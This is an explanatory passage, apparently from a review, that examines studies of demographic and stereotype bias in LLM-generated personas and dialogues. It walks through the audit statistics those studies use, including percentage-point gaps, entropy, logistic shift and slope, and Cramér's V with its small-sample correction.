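A persona in a dialogue may also talk about someone else. Social psychologists have found that people describe behaviour they expect from a group in more abstract terms than behaviour that surprises them, a tendency known as the linguistic expectancy bias. For example, they might say that a German who arrives on time "is punctual", but that one who arrives late "missed the 9.15 train". The abstract description presents a single event as a trait, which helps maintain the stereotype.

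In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this bias in model-written text. They first built Self-Stereo, a dataset of stereotypes that people had applied to themselves, drawn from 867 comments on a Reddit thread. Each of its 710 entries pairs a group with an attribute, such as "German" with "always on time". Six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then wrote short texts about a person with the stereotypical attribute, its negation ("not always on time") or a random one ("hates mice"). The models wrote as a plain assistant and as 11 personas defined by politics or generation.

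Three measures stood in for abstraction:

- *Concreteness* is the average of human ratings for the words in a text, from 1 for very abstract to 5 for very concrete.
- *Specificity* also runs from 1 to 5. For nouns it depends on their position in WordNet, a database in which "poodle" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". For adjectives it depends on how many related words and senses they have.
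- *Negation* is the share of negating words, which people use more when behaviour contradicts a stereotype.

The models showed little sign of the bias. It predicts more concrete wording when someone contradicts a stereotype, such as a German who is late, but all three Qwen models were slightly less concrete in such cases. The largest scored 2.99 for concreteness with the stereotype and 2.93 with its negation. The models used negations almost only when the prompt contained one. Personas usually changed concreteness by less than 0.1 and barely changed specificity. Whether the persona belonged to the group being described also made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B's descriptions of Millennials scored 3.02 for concreteness when it wrote as a Millennial and 3.03 when it wrote as a Baby Boomer.

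Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes, whichever persona the model is given. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that personas make little difference. The expectancy bias is a difference in how abstractly expected and unexpected behaviour are described, but the models wrote about mice as abstractly as about punctuality, so they may write generic prose about everyone. The human texts were more concrete, at 3.35 against 3.06 for Llama and 2.92 for Qwen, but they were short comments by people about themselves, which makes them a poor match for descriptions of someone else. The study also had no human texts about negated or random attributes, which could have shown whether the three measures detect the bias in people.

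The personas did change the content. The team read 720 texts from the two largest models and rated their similarity to the assistant's texts at 2.7 out of 5 for stereotypical attributes. The tone was positive throughout, and the texts often portrayed members of marginalised groups as resilient despite hardship.

### Covert harms in workplace conversations

Colleagues in generated dialogues can speak much less kindly about someone who is absent. *They are uncultured* (Dammu, Jung et al., 2024) had eight models continue a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant from another group. The groups were either White and Black Americans or Brahmins and Dalits, who are at opposite ends of the Indian caste hierarchy. The study used four occupations and collected 30 conversations for each combination of model, pair of groups and occupation, for a total of 1,920.

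They checked each conversation for seven covert harms. Five are threats described in social psychology: reducing the applicant to a category, doubting the competence or the morals of the applicant's group, and treating that group as a danger to the colleagues' resources or values. The other two are disparaging the group and lowering the applicant's chance of getting the job. In one example, a colleague worries that the applicant might have trouble communicating because the team is mostly White. GPT-4-Turbo applied the labels and agreed with experts on 76% to 93% of a sample, depending on the harm.

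At least one harm appeared in 68.85% of the conversations about caste and 47.81% of those about race. All six open models produced harmful content. GPT-3.5 produced it about caste but not about race. GPT-4-Turbo rarely produced any, though it was also the model used to judge the conversations. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored most of the conversations below its recommended threshold for human review.

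These rates are weak evidence of how often harm would appear in ordinary persona dialogues. The prompt stated the colleagues' group and opened with a remark about the applicant's group, so the models were continuing a conversation already about group membership. The open models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, are also several generations old.

Caste bias persisted after those models. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) had GPT-4 write stories about birth rituals in four Indian states and found that the dominant castes' share of the stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 to 54 percentage points. Asking for more diverse stories did not reliably help. In *FairI Tales* (2025), models tended to judge Dalits negatively and Brahmins positively. Neither result concerns workplace conversations, so they are evidence that the bias persists but do not confirm the 2024 rates.

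### Who gives way

Single replies can't show deference, because it takes two speakers. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired Persona Hub personas of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher, and simulated conversations with six models. In human groups, leaders say "we" more and "I" less than others do, and four of the models reproduced this pattern. With GPT-5, words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.15% of the junior speaker's words and 0.77% of the senior's. Senior personas were also more persuasive in all six models. With GPT-5, they persuaded their partner in 18.2% of conversations, compared with 15.7% for junior personas.

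Deference to rank in generated dialogues may be realistic, since people defer to rank too. It becomes a problem when the personas already link rank to a group. Pairing each of the three senior nurses in the table with each of the seven ward nurses gives 21 conversations. A Filipino nurse is the junior partner in 12 of them and the senior partner in none, so even if the model bases deference only on rank, Filipino nurses will defer to others and never be deferred to.

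*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested the effect of group membership without rank. The study kept the opening arguments fixed and changed only the speakers' gender or race. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In one task the speakers had to agree on the answer to a hard science question, and in another one speaker tried to change the other's mind about a social or political claim.

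The bias ran opposite to the usual stereotypes. GPT-4o without a persona changed its mind 66.4% of the time when it argued with a White persona, compared with 78.7% for an Asian persona. In the science task, men and White personas were also more willing to adopt their partner's answer. The team compares this with public distrust of elites, but training against prejudice might also explain it, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Speakers were also easier to persuade when they shared a gender or race with their partner. So if Liza gives way to Joan, her rank or her "gentle" description may explain it better than her origin.

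### From one reply to a whole conversation

Each turn in a dialogue is a reply from a persona, so findings on single replies apply fairly directly to an opening turn. Later turns also depend on what the partner says, and the same model may also write the partner's turns. Liu, Diab and Fried list their reliance on single statements as a limitation.

The subject of the conversation also matters. Wang and colleagues found that answers to questions about identity and politics resembled an outsider's, but they did not find this in annotation tasks. A conversation about the medication round might therefore show less of the effect, unless the model brings up Liza's origin unprompted.

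The patterns mostly persisted when researchers tracked them over a conversation. With GPT-5, the gap between junior and senior speakers in their use of words such as "I" shrank from 0.52 percentage points at turn 5 to 0.40 at turn 15, while the gap in persuasion went from 2.9 to 2.8. In the first round of experiments by Li, Liu and Feng, DeepSeek-V3's Black personas were 20 points more successful at persuading White personas than White personas were at persuading them. By the fifth round, the difference was 24 points.

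An audit of single replies can also miss a bias that appears in dialogue. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered science questions alone, its accuracy varied by at most 2.2 points between gender personas. But when a partner without a persona had to decide whether to adopt the persona's answer, the adoption rate varied by 10.8 points.

*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compares four synthetic datasets of complete counselling dialogues with three collected from people. The synthetic conversations averaged between 6 and 18 turns, and the human ones about 36. In the two datasets where people wrote the client messages, clients started with short messages, opened up in the middle and became brief again. Synthetic clients mostly disclosed a great deal at the start. They also gave fewer short answers and more often expressed improvement or asked for advice, which Qi and Inaba describe as overly cooperative.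 The third human-collected dataset used model-written client messages for privacy, and its clients behaved much like the synthetic ones. This suggests that the difference comes from the model, not only from the shorter synthetic sessions. However, the comparison mixes languages and settings, and the automatic labels for client behaviour agreed only moderately with human labels.

A cooperative client is plausible, so the distortion again lies in the proportions. In *Beyond Individual Personas*, Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing ways of generating dialogues, including the one behind Synthetic-Persona-Chat, and found the same problem in conversations with assistants and in dialogues based on Reddit. Even when each conversation fit its persona, the whole set could have the wrong mix of users, for example too many who explore and too few who make a brief request and leave.

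More varied personas may not be enough to correct this. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) describes medical dialogues with patients who differ in age, background, gender identity and sexual orientation, but acknowledges that the generating model still influences the dialogues' language and medical content. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), which simulates counselling clients who resist, warns that demographic details could link resistance to particular groups, and calls for fairness audits. Qi and Inaba's comparison did not separate clients by demographic group, so it does not show whether models make some groups more compliant than others.

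## Measuring who appears in the dataset

Composition is the easiest of the three levels to measure, because an auditor only has to count the personas in each group and compare the shares with a baseline. Van der Linden and colleagues adapted the method for their audit of American occupations from earlier research on Google Image Search, which compared the share of women in the pictures for a job with the share of women among people who do it.

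The audit covered 41 occupations and four models: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. The team used one fixed prompt to request a profile of, for example, a nurse "in the United States", with seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The prompt didn't mention diversity. Each persona came from a separate conversation at the model's default settings. Three of the models generated 10,000 personas per occupation, and DeepSeek generated 1,000. The team reports a total of over 1.5 million, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. The baseline was 2023 employment data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

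### Percentage-point gaps

The percentage-point gap is a group's share of the personas minus its share of the real workforce. In 2023, 52% of American housekeepers were Hispanic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In all four models, close to 100% of the housekeeper personas were Hispanic, a gap of about +48 points. Across all occupations and models, the gap averaged −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers.

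The significance of a gap in percentage points depends on the size of the group. White people make up 77% of employed Americans and Black people 13%, so a loss of 9 points removes most of the Black workers, while a loss of 31 points leaves more than half of the White workers.

The four average gaps add up to −11, although they should roughly cancel out because a larger share for one group means a smaller share for others. The sum is negative because the official figures treat Hispanic as an ethnicity that people of any race can have, and 89% of Hispanic people in the labour force also count as White. The models could assign several labels to a persona but did so for fewer than 1% of personas.

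Suppose a model copied the American labour force perfectly but labelled every Hispanic person only as Hispanic. Hispanic people are 19% of the labour force, and 89% of them are White, so the measured White share would fall by about 17 points, from 76% to 59%. As much as half of the −31 points may therefore come from labelling. The same labelling would lower the Black share by only about one point, because 5% of Hispanic people in the labour force are Black.

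### Top-1 share and entropy

Two other measures describe how concentrated a set of personas is, and an auditor can calculate both without a baseline. The top-1 share is the share of the most common group. If 64 of 100 personas are men, it is 0.64. Shannon entropy takes every group into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of group i, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are the same size (1 bit for two groups, 2 bits for four).

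In the median occupation of the 41, women hold about 36% of the real jobs. The entropy of a 64/36 split is

H = −(0.64 × log₂ 0.64 + 0.36 × log₂ 0.36) = 0.41 + 0.53 = 0.94 bits

If the personas for that occupation were split 99/1 instead, the entropy would be

H = −(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) = 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits

Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of groups, which is 1.92 for the first set and 1.06 for the second. The second set still includes two genders, but nearly all of its personas have the same one.

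The median top-1 gender share was 1.00 for both DeepSeek and Mistral, a clear example of modal generation. In at least 21 of the 41 occupations, each model gave practically every persona within the occupation the same gender.

The separate conversations may have made this worse, as separate calls did in Jang and colleagues' tests. Requesting many personas at once could produce a wider spread than this audit found.

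The overall racial spread of Gemini's personas was close to that of the real workforce, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. With housekeepers grouped as Hispanic or non-Hispanic, entropy is 1.00 bits in the real workforce and about 0.01 in Gemini's personas. An auditor therefore also needs results for each occupation, because a dataset can have a realistic spread overall and almost no variety within an occupation.

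A dataset can also have a realistic spread but the wrong share for each group. A split of 60/20/15/5 has the same entropy whichever group makes up the 60%. Of the four models, Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers in the regressions below, despite its near-realistic spread. The top-1 share has the same limitation, since it is 1.00 whether all the engineers are men or all are women. Neither measure shows how strongly ethnicity depends on occupation across the dataset. Auditors use Cramér's V, a measure of association, for that.

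### Separating a shift from exaggeration

An average gap can hide errors in opposite directions. A model might overrepresent women in every occupation, or it might overrepresent them where they are already common and underrepresent them where they are rare. In the second case, the errors could cancel out, leaving an average gap of zero in a dataset much more segregated by gender than the workforce.

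To separate the two patterns, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each group:

logit(m) = α + β(b − b₀)

In this equation, m is the group's share of the personas in an occupation, b is its real share, and b₀ is its real share in the median occupation. Using the logit of m, ln(m / (1 − m)), keeps the fitted shares between 0% and 100%.

At the median occupation, b equals b₀, so the last term is zero and the intercept α alone determines the fitted persona share. The shift is that share minus b₀. For women across all four models, α is −0.85, which corresponds to a share of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. The real share, b₀, is 36%, so the shift is about −6 points.

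The slope β describes how fast the persona share rises with the real share. The team reports β − 1, which is zero for a dataset that tracks the workforce point for point. A positive value means the personas exaggerate existing differences between occupations, and a negative value means they flatten them.

| | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap (points) | slightly positive | −31 | −9 | +17 | +12 |
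| Shift, all models pooled | −6.1 | −32.1 | −10.8 | +9.4 | +3.4 |
| Shift, GPT-4 | +10.7 | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 |
| Shift, Gemini | −7.6 | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
| Shift, DeepSeek | +9.1 | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Shift, Mistral | +6.9 | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 |
| Slope deviation, pooled | +0.17 | +1.13 | −0.89 | +0.43 | +2.10 |

The small slope deviation for women understates the gender stereotyping in the personas, so the team is too generous in describing the separate models as showing minimal gender stereotyping. Women's real shares across occupations already cover most of the range from 0% to 100%, which leaves the persona shares little room to rise faster on average. The original coefficients are more informative. With DeepSeek's β of 27.6, the curve gives 5% women for an occupation where women hold 26% of the jobs, and 93% for one where they hold 46%, so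 a 20-point difference in the workforce becomes an 88-point difference among the personas. The published figures come from a method that gives less weight to unusual occupations, but the unweighted fit still gives 21% and 73% for the same two occupations.

### Why the pooled figures differ from the averages

The average gap counts every occupation equally, so a few extreme ones can dominate it. If a group is 4 points short in nine occupations and 87 points over in a tenth, its average gap is about +5 points, even though it is underrepresented in all but one. The shift describes only the middle of the range.

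Asian workers were overrepresented by 87 points among Mistral's biologists and by 82 among DeepSeek's librarians, which helped push their average gap to +12 points. But at the median occupation, three of the four models put them below their real share of about 4%. Hispanic workers had similar extremes, including +92 points among Mistral's nurse practitioners and +79 among DeepSeek's chefs. Their pooled shift was also well below their average gap.

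The figures for women are harder to reconcile. Three models have a positive shift and only Gemini has a negative one, and the unweighted average of the four is +4.8 points, but the pooled shift is −6.1. Unequal numbers of personas can't explain the discrepancy, because the average stays positive even when DeepSeek is given a tenth of the weight of the others.

The likely explanation is the fitting method. The main results come from robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that would otherwise pull strongly on the curve. Women were most overrepresented in fields such as engineering and software development, where few real women work. These occupations lie far above the curve, so giving them less weight would lower it. The appendix shows that Gemini's shift is −7.6 points in the robust fit but about +1 in the unweighted one. In the unweighted fits, all four models put women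 above their real share at the median occupation.

The robust fits also make the results look more precise than 41 occupations can justify. In the unweighted fit for GPT-4, the 95% interval for the share of women at the median occupation runs from about 36%, the real share, to 58%. The intervals for the other three models also include 36%. It's therefore unclear whether the models overrepresent or underrepresent women in the middle of the range. The evidence is much stronger for the steep S-shaped curve, with too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones.

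### When a flat slope means absence

For Black workers the slope deviation is −0.89, which the team's scheme classes as "stereotype reduction". That label doesn't necessarily mean an improvement, because a model would have a slope of zero whether it made 13% of the personas in every occupation Black or none of them. In both cases, the share of Black personas wouldn't follow the differences between real occupations. Only the shift distinguishes the two cases.

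At the median occupation, Black workers make up 11.1% of the real workforce, but the fitted share of Black personas is 0.3%, a shift of −10.8 points. That is about 30 Black personas in 10,000, compared with 1,110 Black workers in a workforce of the same size. Reweighting the dataset to population shares would mean counting each Black persona about 37 times.

You can follow the pooled curve to see where Black workers reappear:

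| Real share of Black workers | Fitted share of personas |
|---|---|
| 11% (median occupation) | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 33% (bus drivers) | 24% |
| 36% (security guards) | 37% |

These values come from a fitted curve rather than counts, but they match what van der Linden and colleagues found in the personas. Black workers appeared mainly in a few stereotyped occupations, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's, a pattern the researchers call near-erasure.

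This result does not depend on the fitting method, unlike the shift for women. Gemini's estimate for the median occupation is the highest of the four unweighted estimates, at about 2%, and the upper end of its 95% interval is near 4%, far below the real 11%.

### Reversed majorities and overcorrection

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (about one in six), modal generation produced mostly personas of the gender that is in the minority among real workers. Some of these reversals may mean little. When a model makes all its personas women in an occupation that is 52% men, the error is the lack of variety, since women are nearly half of the real workers. A female majority among engineers is more notable because it contradicts both the workforce and the stereotype.

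Counter-stereotypical overcorrection is a model's tendency to overrepresent a group in occupations where that group is rare or stereotypically out of place, sometimes so much that it becomes the new default. In this audit, the overcorrection was selective. Women gained most in prestigious professions, such as engineer, author and biologist, while men remained overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

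Other studies have found a more general tilt towards women. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, generated personas and biographies without specifying a gender, then identified it mainly from pronouns. Women outnumbered men on average across models and occupations. Newer models were also more likely than older ones to refer to a doctor as "she", and the team infers from this that developers had intervened. Citing personal communication, the researchers add that developers of commercial models probably knew about the change, though none had formally published it.

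In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per model for each occupation. They identified the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up at least 80% in only five. Depending on the model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US labour figures.

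They then ranked the occupations from the most male to the most female and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For all ten models, the order was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed than to the real workforce. The difference was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54) and larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34). The ratings came from a study published in 2003 and the labour figures from 2023, so some of the difference may reflect how occupations changed in between.

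The result shows why the overall share of women and the pattern across occupations need separate measures. If a model generates more women in every occupation, the overall share rises, but nurses can remain the most female group and mechanics the most male. An auditor who looked only at the overall share would conclude that the model had overcome the stereotype.

Whether overcorrection does harm depends on how the dataset is used. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that overrepresenting women in science could be read as aspirational, given how few there are in some fields. That argument suits a careers brochure better than simulated survey respondents, where a surplus of female engineers would distort the answers. If every engineer in a training set is a woman, one default has replaced another and the engineers still don't vary by gender.

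### What the four models have in common

Some distortions appear in all four models. Each underrepresents White and Black workers and almost always makes housekeepers Hispanic. Van der Linden and colleagues infer that these distortions come from shared training data and conventions rather than the quirks of individual models. This is plausible, since developers train on much of the same web text and may clean it in similar ways. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that filters on training text skew it towards what outsiders write about a group and away from what members write about themselves.

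But the models agree less than these examples suggest. Gemini is the only one with a clear surplus of Asian workers at the median occupation. The Hispanic shift there is almost zero for DeepSeek but +12.5 points for Mistral. The two American models' shifts for women differ by 18 points, although much of that difference comes from the robust fit. All four models' shifts for Black workers are within half a point of each other, partly because a shortfall can't be larger than the real share. If that share is 11.1%, models that generate almost no Black workers will all fall short by nearly 11.1 points.

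Post-training is a rival explanation for what remains, and the same review lists it as a cause of one-dimensional portrayals. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which predates today's intensive post-training, and found that men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. This fits the idea that post-training produced the tilt towards women, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from different text. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be far more convincing.

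No single cause accounts for all the racial results. Modal generation could explain why Black workers disappear. Even in the occupations where they are most overrepresented, such as nursing assistants (38%) and security guards (36%), they aren't a majority, so a model that always chose the majority group would never choose them. But the same model would choose White workers in most occupations, and these models underrepresent them. Something else must also be making the models generate fewer White workers. Efforts to make models more inclusive might do this. The prompt might too, because it asked for an "ethnicity", and American official statistics classify Hispanic as an ethnicity but White, Black and Asian as races. The prompt also listed the name before gender and ethnicity. If the models filled in the fields in that order, a few frequently generated names could have determined both.

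There is good reason to suspect that the prompt influences which groups appear. When Amidei and colleagues gave GPT-4o personality questionnaires instead of occupations, 99% of its personas were White. In the occupational audit, GPT-4's fitted White share at the median occupation was only 55%. These are different models, but such a large difference suggests that the task strongly affects which group becomes the default. All four models in the occupational audit received the same prompt, so their agreement could reflect either a common bias or a common reaction to its wording. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation, and they recommend that future audits use five to ten paraphrases of the prompt and vary settings such as temperature.

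The official figures used as the baseline lack a non-binary category and don't report combinations such as Black women in each occupation, so a dataset could match the shares of Black workers and of women while containing almost no Black women. Their racial categories are also American, and an audit of German or Brazilian personas would need different groups and statistics. Newer models have replaced the four in the audit, so its percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would write. To find out, a developer has to repeat the count with the model, prompt and target population of the actual dataset.

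## Measuring which traits go together

An auditor can measure associations without population data by cross-tabulating two attributes and measuring how far the counts differ from those expected if the attributes were independent.

Suppose a dataset has 500 women and 500 men, each either an engineer or a nurse. The counts expected under independence are in brackets.

| | Engineers | Nurses | Total |
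|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 (250) | 400 (250) | 500 |
| Men | 400 (250) | 100 (250) | 500 |

An expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of personas, so here it is 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Every cell is off by 150 and contributes 150² / 250 = 90, so χ² is 360. Ten times as many personas in the same proportions would give 3,600. Cramér's V, which the statistician Harald Cramér published in 1946, removes this dependence on size:

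V = √(χ² / (n × k)), where k = min(r − 1, c − 1)

Here n is the number of personas, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. For this table, k is 1 and V is √(360 / 1,000), or 0.6. V is 0 when the attributes are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other.

V measures how strong an association is in the data, not how good the evidence for it is. Among the ten invented nurses, V between family origin and seniority is 0.53. It would also be 0.53 for a thousand nurses in the same proportions, but chance could explain the association only in the group of ten.

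V also has no direction. If you swap the women and men in the table, most engineers are women and V is still 0.6, so an auditor has to look at the cells to tell a stereotype from its reverse. V depends on the dataset's composition as well. If only 100 of the 1,000 personas are engineers, and all 100 are men, V is only 0.33 even though no woman is an engineer, because most men are nurses too. Hamada (2025), in *On the maximum of Cramér's V*, disputes the standard statement that the measure's maximum is 1. If a dataset contains no men, there is no association with gender to measure, so an auditor should check composition first.

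### The Persona Brainstorm Audit

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, based an audit on V. They asked 12 models, nine from OpenAI and three from Mistral, to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles". Each profile had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 personas per model and removed exact duplicates. GPT-5 had 3 duplicates and Mistral-medium had 2,060.

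The models used very different numbers of labels. GPT-5 wrote 1,128 ethnicities and GPT-4o wrote 57. The team had GPT-5 merge the labels into fewer categories, and people checked the results. This left 3 genders, 6 ethnicities, 5 sexual orientations, 3 social classes, 5 education levels, 18 occupational groups and 15 interests. The team kept only the 50 most frequent names. They then computed V for the 16 pairings of four identity attributes with four social ones.

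Raw values of V are hard to compare between tables of different sizes. By convention, the thresholds for a small, medium and large effect are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 when k is 1. For larger tables, auditors divide these thresholds by √k, so the threshold for a large effect always corresponds to χ² / n = 0.25. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), which applies V to automated decisions, lists thresholds that follow this rule but cautions that their interpretation may depend on context.

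Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that the three thresholds become 0.33, 0.66 and 1.0. They call a score above 1.0 "very high bias". For gender and occupation k is 2 and the large threshold is 0.35, so GPT-5's score of 1.066 corresponds to a V of about 0.37. Averaged over the 12 models, the scores are:

| | Social class | Education | Occupation | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.960 | 1.155 | 1.195 | 1.143 |
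| Gender | 0.478 | 0.424 | 0.976 | 1.013 |
| Ethnicity | 0.664 | 0.725 | 1.091 | 0.902 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.405 | 0.431 | 0.872 | 0.741 |

The models gave men and women fairly similar levels of education but different jobs. The association with gender, converted back to V, is about 0.11 for education and 0.34 for occupation. Men were more often engineers, skilled workers and drivers, and women more often worked in design, healthcare and media. In GPT-4's personas, 27% of the women would have to change occupational group to match the men's distribution, compared with 45% in Mistral-medium's. Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of work. Mistral-medium put 57% of them in creative and design jobs, and GPT-5 mini put 41% in IT.

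Name and occupation have the highest score, but this ranking depends on the normalisation. Their average V is about 0.26, lower than for gender and occupation. The published scores fit a large-effect threshold of 0.22 for this pair, the value for k = 5. With 50 names and 18 occupational groups, k is 17 and the usual rule gives 0.12, which would raise the score above 2. So the audit shows that names and jobs are related, but not that they are more strongly related than the other pairs in absolute terms.

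A name carries information about gender and ethnicity, so the association between name and occupation partly repeats the associations that gender and ethnicity have with occupation. Part of it may also come from stock characters, such as an architect who keeps appearing under the same name with a different hobby each time. Removing exact duplicates won't catch these repeats.

### Crossing gender with sexual orientation

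Two attributes can each look unrelated to a third while their combination is closely related to it. Suppose a dataset has 100 bisexual men, 100 heterosexual men, 100 bisexual women and 100 heterosexual women. The model makes 60 of the bisexual men and 60 of the heterosexual women lower-class, but only 20 in each of the other two groups. The lower-class share is then 40% for men, women, bisexual personas and heterosexual personas alike, so V is zero for both gender and orientation, but it is 0.41 across the four combined groups.

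An intersectional analysis examines such combined groups. Cao and colleagues applied it to social class, which had fairly low scores with both gender and sexual orientation. Six of the 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, often made bisexual men lower-class but spread gay and heterosexual men more evenly across classes. Most models put bisexual women mainly in the middle class. Most models also made heterosexual men upper-class more often than heterosexual women.

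Most models put many gay, lesbian and bisexual personas in creative work and few in engineering. But lesbian personas are women, so the low share of engineers among them could reflect gender as well as sexual orientation. Comparing them with heterosexual female personas would separate the two effects.

The team reports percentages for the combined groups but no scores, so the reader can't tell how much chance contributes to the differences. This problem grows with every attribute an auditor adds. Three genders, five orientations and six ethnicities make 90 groups. Crossing those with 18 occupational groups makes 1,620 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 personas would have about six per cell on average.

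### Correcting V for small samples

V tends to be too high when cells contain few records, because chance alone can then produce a large value (*A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables*, 2018). If two attributes are unrelated, χ² still averages about (r − 1)(c − 1). For 50 names and 18 occupational groups, that is 49 × 17 = 833. With 500 personas, V would be about √(833 / (500 × 17)), or 0.31, even though names and jobs were unrelated.

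Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposed a correction that helps most with large tables and small samples. It subtracts the amount that chance is expected to contribute, and slightly adjusts the numbers of rows and columns:

φ̃² = max(0, χ² / n − (r − 1)(c − 1) / (n − 1))

r̃ = r − (r − 1)² / (n − 1)

c̃ = c − (c − 1)² / (n − 1)

Ṽ = √(φ̃² / min(r̃ − 1, c̃ − 1))

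In the example with 500 personas, the subtraction reduces V to 0. In the table of engineers and nurses, which has only four cells and 1,000 personas, it reduces V only from 0.600 to 0.599.

Cao and colleagues used the uncorrected version. With 10,000 personas, unrelated names and occupations would have a V of about 0.07, which counts as medium bias on their scale. Their name tables include only personas with one of 50 names, and they do not report how many there were. Correcting the average V for name and occupation would lower it from 0.26 to about 0.23 if a third of the personas had one of those names, and to 0.14 if only a tenth did. The association is probably not an artefact, but its size is uncertain.

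The team repeated the audit for six models with 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 personas. Most scores were stable, and for 10 of the 16 pairs no model's severity label changed. Name and occupation had the weakest absolute agreement between sample sizes, at 0.746 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A chance component that shrinks as the sample grows could explain this, but the team doesn't report whether the scores fell.

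The correction assumes that personas are independent. These personas came in lists of 20, and the earlier profiles in a list can influence the later ones. Ten thousand of them may therefore provide less evidence than 10,000 personas requested separately.

### Newer models are not consistently better

Averaged over all 16 pairs, the scores of OpenAI's main models fell at first and then rose:

| Model | Mean score |
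|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 0.950 |

Size did not predict the scores either. The smallest model had the lowest score in the GPT-5 family, and the largest had the lowest in the GPT-4.1 family. The mean can also move in the opposite direction from a particular stereotype. GPT-5 had the second-highest mean of the 12 models but also the largest share of men among its nurses, at 12%, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

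Results from later models give some support for this. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) audited 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted the associations that human raters considered harmful. Models that users rated more highly on a public leaderboard had slightly more of these associations, with a rank correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Model size made no detectable difference.

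### Whether the prompt creates the associations

Cao and colleagues asked for "diverse" profiles in every run. A model trying to fit many identities into a list of 20 might write one representative figure for each, such as a non-binary artist, and so create associations that an ordinary request would not. Removing "diverse" from the prompt would test this, but the team did not try it.

They also tried adding instructions. One told the model to act as an expert in user experience research. Another asked for diversity in gender, age, ethnicity and other attributes, and told the model to avoid stereotypes. Neither significantly reduced the score for any of the 16 pairs. In one-sided tests for a reduction, the p-values were above 0.5 for all 16 pairs with the first instruction and for 14 with the second, which suggests that the average scores for those pairs went up slightly.

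The team concludes that the audit is robust and that prompting alone is not enough to remove bias. The results support the conclusion about prompting better than the one about robustness. With the debiasing instruction, severity labels changed by only about a third of a level on average, but the order of the models changed a lot. For gender and occupation, the rank correlation between the original and debiased scores was −0.03. This estimate is noisy because there were only six models, but it gives little reason to expect a ranking from one prompt to hold for another.

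*StereoTales* provides a partial check on the effect of asking for diversity, since its standard prompt does not do so. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character and a situation, such as a non-binary person going to a party. Three models then extracted 19 attributes from each story. The team used the corrected V to find related attributes and a second measure, lift, to find the values responsible:

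Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Lift is how common a value is within a group divided by how common it is overall. The team kept statistically significant combinations with a lift of at least 2. This threshold works well for rare values but misses common ones. In the table of engineers and nurses, 80% of women are nurses compared with 50% of everyone, so the lift is only 1.6 despite the strong association. If more than half of all the characters have a value, its lift can never reach 2.

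All 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. Cao and colleagues found a similar association in most of their models, so a request for diversity can't be the only cause. But the story prompt asked for details that reveal the character's background, which may also have encouraged typical choices.

Here, the wording of the instruction made some difference. Telling the models to focus on fairness and objectivity had no measurable effect, but telling them not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The debiasing instruction in the persona audit also prohibited stereotypes, but it asked for diversity as well, and the two requests may have worked against each other.

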